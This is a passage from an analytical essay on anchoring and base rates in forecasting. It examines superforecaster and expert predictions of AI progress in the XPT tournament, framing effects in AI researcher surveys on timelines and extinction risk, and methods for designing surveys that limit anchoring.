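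The advice assumes that a relevant class exists, but often there are several. A tram could be classed as a rail project or, because it runs along streets, as a road project. If Edinburgh's planners had treated their line as a road project, the budget with an even chance of being exceeded would have been £293 million instead of £357 million, and their own £320 million would have looked generous. Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. With 46 rail projects, the uplift that leaves a 10 per cent risk of overrun depends on the four or five projects with the worst overruns.

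Using a base rate as the anchor also assumes that the past resembles the future. This looks reasonable for transport costs. Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) studied 258 projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* and found that estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. The assumption is much less reasonable for a technology that is changing quickly. Sometimes the technology's growth rate is stable. The useful base rate is then the past growth rate, and a forecaster who starts from the past level will be too low every time.

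Even with a good class and a stable world, the forecaster still has to adjust by the right amount. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed a rule for this in *Intuitive Prediction*:

forecast = class average + r × (estimate from the case itself − class average)

Here r is roughly the correlation between estimates of that kind and actual outcomes. Suppose similar projects took 100 weeks on average and a team plans for 40. The forecast should be 82 weeks if such plans predict poorly (r = 0.3) and 52 weeks if they predict well (r = 0.8). A manager who starts at 100 and stops at 90 has adjusted too little in both cases, even though 100 was a good base rate to start from.

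People can also adjust too much. Enke and colleagues gave some of their students a standard problem in which 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. The odds of cancer before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result is about 8.3 times (80/9.6) as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without, so it raises the odds to 8.3 to 99, a probability of 7.8 per cent. On this problem and a similar one, only 11 per cent of answers came within five points of the correct figure, and most of the others were too high. The hundredfold bonus did not help significantly here either. The students saw the base rate but mostly neglected it. A superforecaster would have written down 1 per cent before looking at the test result. That might guard against this mistake, but it increases the risk of staying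 too close to 1 per cent.

### AI progress as the hard case

The best-documented trial of superforecasters on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran it in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked for four months in four stages, discussing the questions in teams and revising their forecasts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They could win prizes for written reasons that improved other people's accuracy. For questions that nobody can check for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

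Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them concern AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects; QuALITY, questions about long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

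| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, an experimental OpenAI model did it without external aids. One surprise does not discredit a forecast of 2.3 per cent, since events that unlikely should sometimes happen. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although all four may stem from one big surprise about language models.

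Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air than was, and the experts' forecast was about twice the superforecasters'. The superforecasters predicted slower technical change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

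Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts were much more accurate than the individual ones, but they did not beat the trend formula either. Both formulas use base rates of a sort, a past level and a past rate of change, and they did well without any adjustment for the particular case. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions on which little happened or an old trend continued. The comparison pools all subjects, so it does not show that extending trends would have predicted the Olympiad result.

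Some of the written reasons suggest that base rates caused the misses on AI. Hadshar quotes a team that traced its disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive to a choice between projecting "very recent trends" and "taking the long view". The long view was that people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years. This reference class is made up of predictions rather than AI systems, and a poor record of predictions is weak evidence about how fast a particular test score will rise.

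The forecasts of spending look even more like anchoring. In a companion analysis, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reports that forecasters who gave low figures for the cost of the largest AI training run applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while those who gave high figures started from company budgets or the cost of past mega-projects. One argument for low spending was that costs had been steady at around $10 million for several years. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, which spending had passed by 2023. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' forecasts imply that spending will grow by 6.4 to 11 per cent a year, compared with 34 to 91 per cent in estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field.

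Teams also made inside-view arguments about the technology, which had little to do with base rates. They argued that bigger models might stop improving, that general AI would need new breakthroughs, and that a system good at single tasks might not manage several at once. Some forecasters did use base rates for hardware prices but took them from old data. Hadshar notes that they unknowingly predicted future prices higher than those already available. Better adjustment would not have fixed that, because the starting number was out of date.

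Other forecasting exercises don't settle the matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021 to 2023, in which people predicted scores on tests such as MATH. According to that review, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and they continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. But experts can be badly low as well. In late 2025 the median expert on a panel run by the same institute as the tournament expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 per cent in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. (That was five problems out of 15, so a few lucky solutions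 could account for much of the gap.)

Forecasts of AI progress are not always too low. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch's analyst guessed from the respondents' written reasons that this was partly because they failed to extend existing trends. If so, past growth in scores would have been a better base rate for those forecasters.

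To find out whether base rates caused the Olympiad miss, researchers could compare the written reasons for that question with the odds people gave. If forecasters who cited the history of AI predictions gave much lower odds than those who argued from the difficulty of the problems, base rates would be a plausible cause. Similar odds in both groups would suggest another cause, perhaps a general scepticism that people justified in different ways. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar for the tournament's long-run questions in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, which they consider consistent with people looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought.

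An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to start from the record of AI predictions, the recent trend in test scores, or no base rate, and then give everyone the same evidence about an unresolved question. Forecasts that stayed close to the assigned starting point would show that it had an effect. The researchers could also see which starting point led to the least accurate forecasts once the question, and preferably many like it, had resolved.

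## Do survey questions and published numbers anchor forecasts about AI?

Surveys of experts supply many of the figures people quote about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The worry that anchoring distorts those figures rests on four claims: that few respondents have a firm estimate before taking the survey, that the questions or briefing material contain numbers, that those numbers shift the answers, and that the shift is large enough to change what the survey seems to show.

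Few respondents probably have a firm estimate. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked respondents in 2023 how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 per cent called it a particular interest, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (2025). Surveys also contain numbers, but most show everyone the same ones, so we can't tell from the results whether the numbers shift answers.

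### Dates for advanced AI

The 2023 survey compared two versions of its questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents saw a list of dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and gave a number of years for each. The first half's answers implied an even chance of such machines within 34 years, and the second half's implied an even chance within 17. The widely quoted date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

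This is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. Anchoring might explain it, since people who have just read "50 years" may find distant dates more natural. But the survey doesn't test that, because one group saw years and the other saw percentages. Without a high and a low anchor to compare, we can't compute an anchoring index. The listed years were also in a different dimension from the probabilities people gave, and Schley and Weingarten found weaker anchoring in such cases.

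Another possible cause is that people are reluctant to state high probabilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance within 17 years. Given a fixed probability of 50 per cent, the researcher answers 17 years. Given fixed dates, the consistent answer for 20 years is a little over 50 per cent, but a cautious person might put 35 per cent, and then 70 per cent for 50 years. A straight line between these points crosses 50 per cent at about 33 years, so the forecast has nearly doubled without any anchoring. If a list of 5, 10 and 25 years produced much earlier forecasts than a list of 20, 50 and 100, that would be better evidence that the listed dates matter.

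AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the same pattern in 2016 among both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The group says it does not know which version produces more reliable answers.

A much larger gap appeared when the survey asked about jobs. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, and their combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the one for tasks. The two dates ought to be close, because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap, which also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The researchers also estimated how far their own fields had already come. Extrapolating those estimates to human-level performance gave about 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations.

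The order of the questions may explain part of the gap between the occupations and tasks answers. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated and dated that too. Someone who has just written "80 years" for the last job has a large number in mind. That number looks like an anchor, but it is also relevant, since machines can't do every occupation before they can do the hardest one. The tasks version didn't prompt respondents to think about the hardest case. It also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the occupations version did not. Dropping the earlier job questions for a random half of respondents would show how much those questions contribute.

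Analysts' choices add more uncertainty. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine thousands of curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment.

All this is a reason to distrust any single date, but it matters less for changes over time. The combined forecast for all tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the forecast for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in both years, so the wording can't easily explain these changes.

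These dates reflect researchers' views in October 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results a year later. Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2026 it asked whether most of its panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence, defined in terms of non-physical work, exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If it does happen, the median expert sees a 50 per cent chance of it by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent between those years.

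Forecasts can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from a sample of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of the sample expected AI to match people at every task by 2030.

### Percentages and odds

The biggest known shift is in estimates of risk. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. People then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30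 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 5 per cent is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000.

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The examples may have served as anchors, since the median of 1 in 15 million is close to the figure in the newborn president example. They may also have taught people how small the chances of rare events are, in which case some of the shift was an improvement. Or the format alone might have caused the shift, because people have to write decimals to give a percentage below 1 but can make X as large as they like in "1 in X". An experiment with four groups, using each format with and without the examples, would separate these possibilities.

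titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the percentages. Most percentages that people come across lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks AI extinction is extremely unlikely but possible picks a number that looks small on that scale, such as 2 or 5. People mostly meet odds of 1 in X in connection with lotteries and lightning, where "1 in a million" is the natural way to express the same opinion. If that is right, titotal argues, the median expert who says 2 per cent might have said 1 in 50,000 in the other format.

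An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. titotal agreed that the effect would be smaller but did not think this settled much, since an effect a thousand times smaller than the one among the college graduates would still change an estimate several hundredfold.

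AI Impacts has defended its own survey, in which the median researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent on most versions of the question. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001 per cent but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave much higher figures, and 50 per cent would be an odd answer from someone trying to express a tiny chance. AI Impacts adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the others, even though they had had more time to encounter other examples of rare events. titotal replied that the anchor is the whole range from 1 to 99, not the nearest whole number. On this view, people who have already stated a percentage will also find it hard to abandon.

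How much the dispute matters depends on which statistic people use. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Take the wording with 38 per cent, and suppose that everyone who answered below 10 per cent really meant one in a million. The median would collapse to one in a million, but the average would still be at least 3.8 per cent, and over a third of the researchers would still see a substantial risk. To explain those answers away too, titotal's argument would have to cover people who wrote 10, 20 or 50 per cent, which is much less plausible. (AI Impacts also points out that four versions of the question gave medians of 5 or 10 per cent, but all four asked for percentages, so they can't test this objection.)

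Experts can also give very small percentages when they want to. The tournament's experts put AI extinction at 0.02 per cent for the nearest date and 3 per cent for 2100, as Hadshar reports. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median expert forecasts for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress:

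| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A percentage scale evidently does not stop experts from giving answers below 1%. It could still affect forecasts for the later dates, where the answers are the round numbers that such a scale encourages. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* listed better methods for eliciting low probabilities among the institute's research aims, but there still seems to be no published experiment comparing the two formats among AI experts.

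### Estimates that other people have published

Forecasters also see numbers in the material they read. The tournament's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates: four of 5 per cent, one of 1 in 10, one of "0 to 10%" and one of 0.05 per cent. The experts' final median of 3 per cent is close to most of these, so some people suspect anchoring. But the superforecasters had the same briefing, and their median was 0.38 per cent, about an eighth of the experts'. The list can't explain that difference unless it influenced the experts much more, and nobody has shown that it did. Because every forecaster had access to the list, we can't tell from the tournament what they would have forecast without it.

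People who are unlikely to have known the published estimates gave similar numbers. The college graduates' median for AI extinction was 2 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had at most discussed the subject a few times had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. This makes it less likely that published estimates keep experts near 5 per cent. These results fit titotal's point about percentages better, though they would also fit a widely shared belief that the risk is small but real.

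Published numbers can also influence forecasts socially. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22 per cent, suspected that others saw the briefing's estimates of around 10 per cent as the pessimists' position and did not want to seem even more extreme. If so, embarrassment would keep answers down even among people whose private estimates had not changed.

The same question arises about Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The anchors in its title are biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs, which Cotra used to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system. The report's central estimate was around 2050, and it became a common reference point among people who work on AI risk. Some of them may have stayed too close to it. But their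 forecasts could also cluster around 2050 without anchoring, because they were looking at the same trends in computing costs, and anyone who thought the analysis was careful had good reason to move towards its conclusion.

Forecasts in this range were also common before Cotra's report existed. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. The AI Impacts forecast for all tasks was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so AI researchers as a group did not move noticeably towards 2050 after the report came out, though most of them had probably never read it. Cotra moved to a median of about 2040 in 2022. To find out whether the report anchored its readers, someone would have had to record their forecasts before they read it, or give some of them a version with a different headline year.

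### The three scenarios

The options a survey offers can also steer people's answers. In its first round in 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that point, choose each description as the best match. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that this is a great deal of progress for the lowest option. Respondents might take it as a minimum and raise their expectations. This would be a framing effect similar to anchoring, but not anchoring in the strict sense, because the options are descriptions rather than numbers.

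An author of the panel's report replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the panellists could understand this. More scenarios would have made the survey longer, which lowers the quality of answers, and other questions in LEAP cover a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author agreed that framing matters and said that LEAP was testing it.

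Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the results were reassuring. The average expert expected 28 per cent of panellists to choose the slow scenario and 23 per cent to choose the rapid one, so most respondents did not seem to find slow progress an unreasonably high bar. Yarrow answered that 95 per cent for slow progress would have looked reassuring too, because people could have said that respondents had seen past the framing. This seems right, because we can't tell from one version of a question how a different version would have changed the answers.

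Yarrow's description of the slow scenario as nearly general AI now looks less accurate, at least for software. In May 2026 the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take human experts about three hours. This estimate doesn't show whether the three options shifted the forecasts in 2025.

The dispute also exposed a separate mistake. The institute had reported the 23 per cent as the chance of rapid progress, when the question was about the share of panellists who would choose rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 51 per cent chance, and would be obvious if it came, might reasonably predict that nearly everyone will choose it. The institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

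### Asking in ways that limit anchoring

Survey designers can limit the influence of other people's numbers by collecting each person's estimate privately before showing any. If they then show the numbers and ask again, they can measure how far people moved, but not how much of the movement was a mistake.

They can also ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, to avoid the narrow ranges that Tversky and Kahneman blamed on starting from a best guess. A survey like the one by AI Impacts could ask for the years by which the chance reaches 10 per cent and 90 per cent before asking for the year when it reaches 50 per cent. The first extreme could itself become an anchor, so half the respondents should give the lowest value first and half the highest. Conservation biologists have done much to develop structured methods for questioning experts, according to *An Analysis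 and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The 272 experts contributed anonymously, which makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things went on as usual, as the team reports in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*. Over $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, a far lower bar than extinction. Even with anonymity, the summary of the group's answers can become an anchor, and asking for percentages can still affect the answers.

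Some researchers have avoided numbers. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence that most are not preoccupied with extinction. An open question gives people no number to start from, but this one measures what worries them most rather than how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

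Surveys that do need numbers can randomise the format to measure how much it affects the answers. AI Impacts already does this for dates, but its headline figures average the two versions, which is a compromise and doesn't show which is more accurate. To find that out, researchers need questions with known answers. The 2023 survey asked about 39 specific tasks in both formats, and AI systems can now do many of them. Scoring the two sets of forecasts separately would show whether people did better with fixed dates or fixed probabilities.
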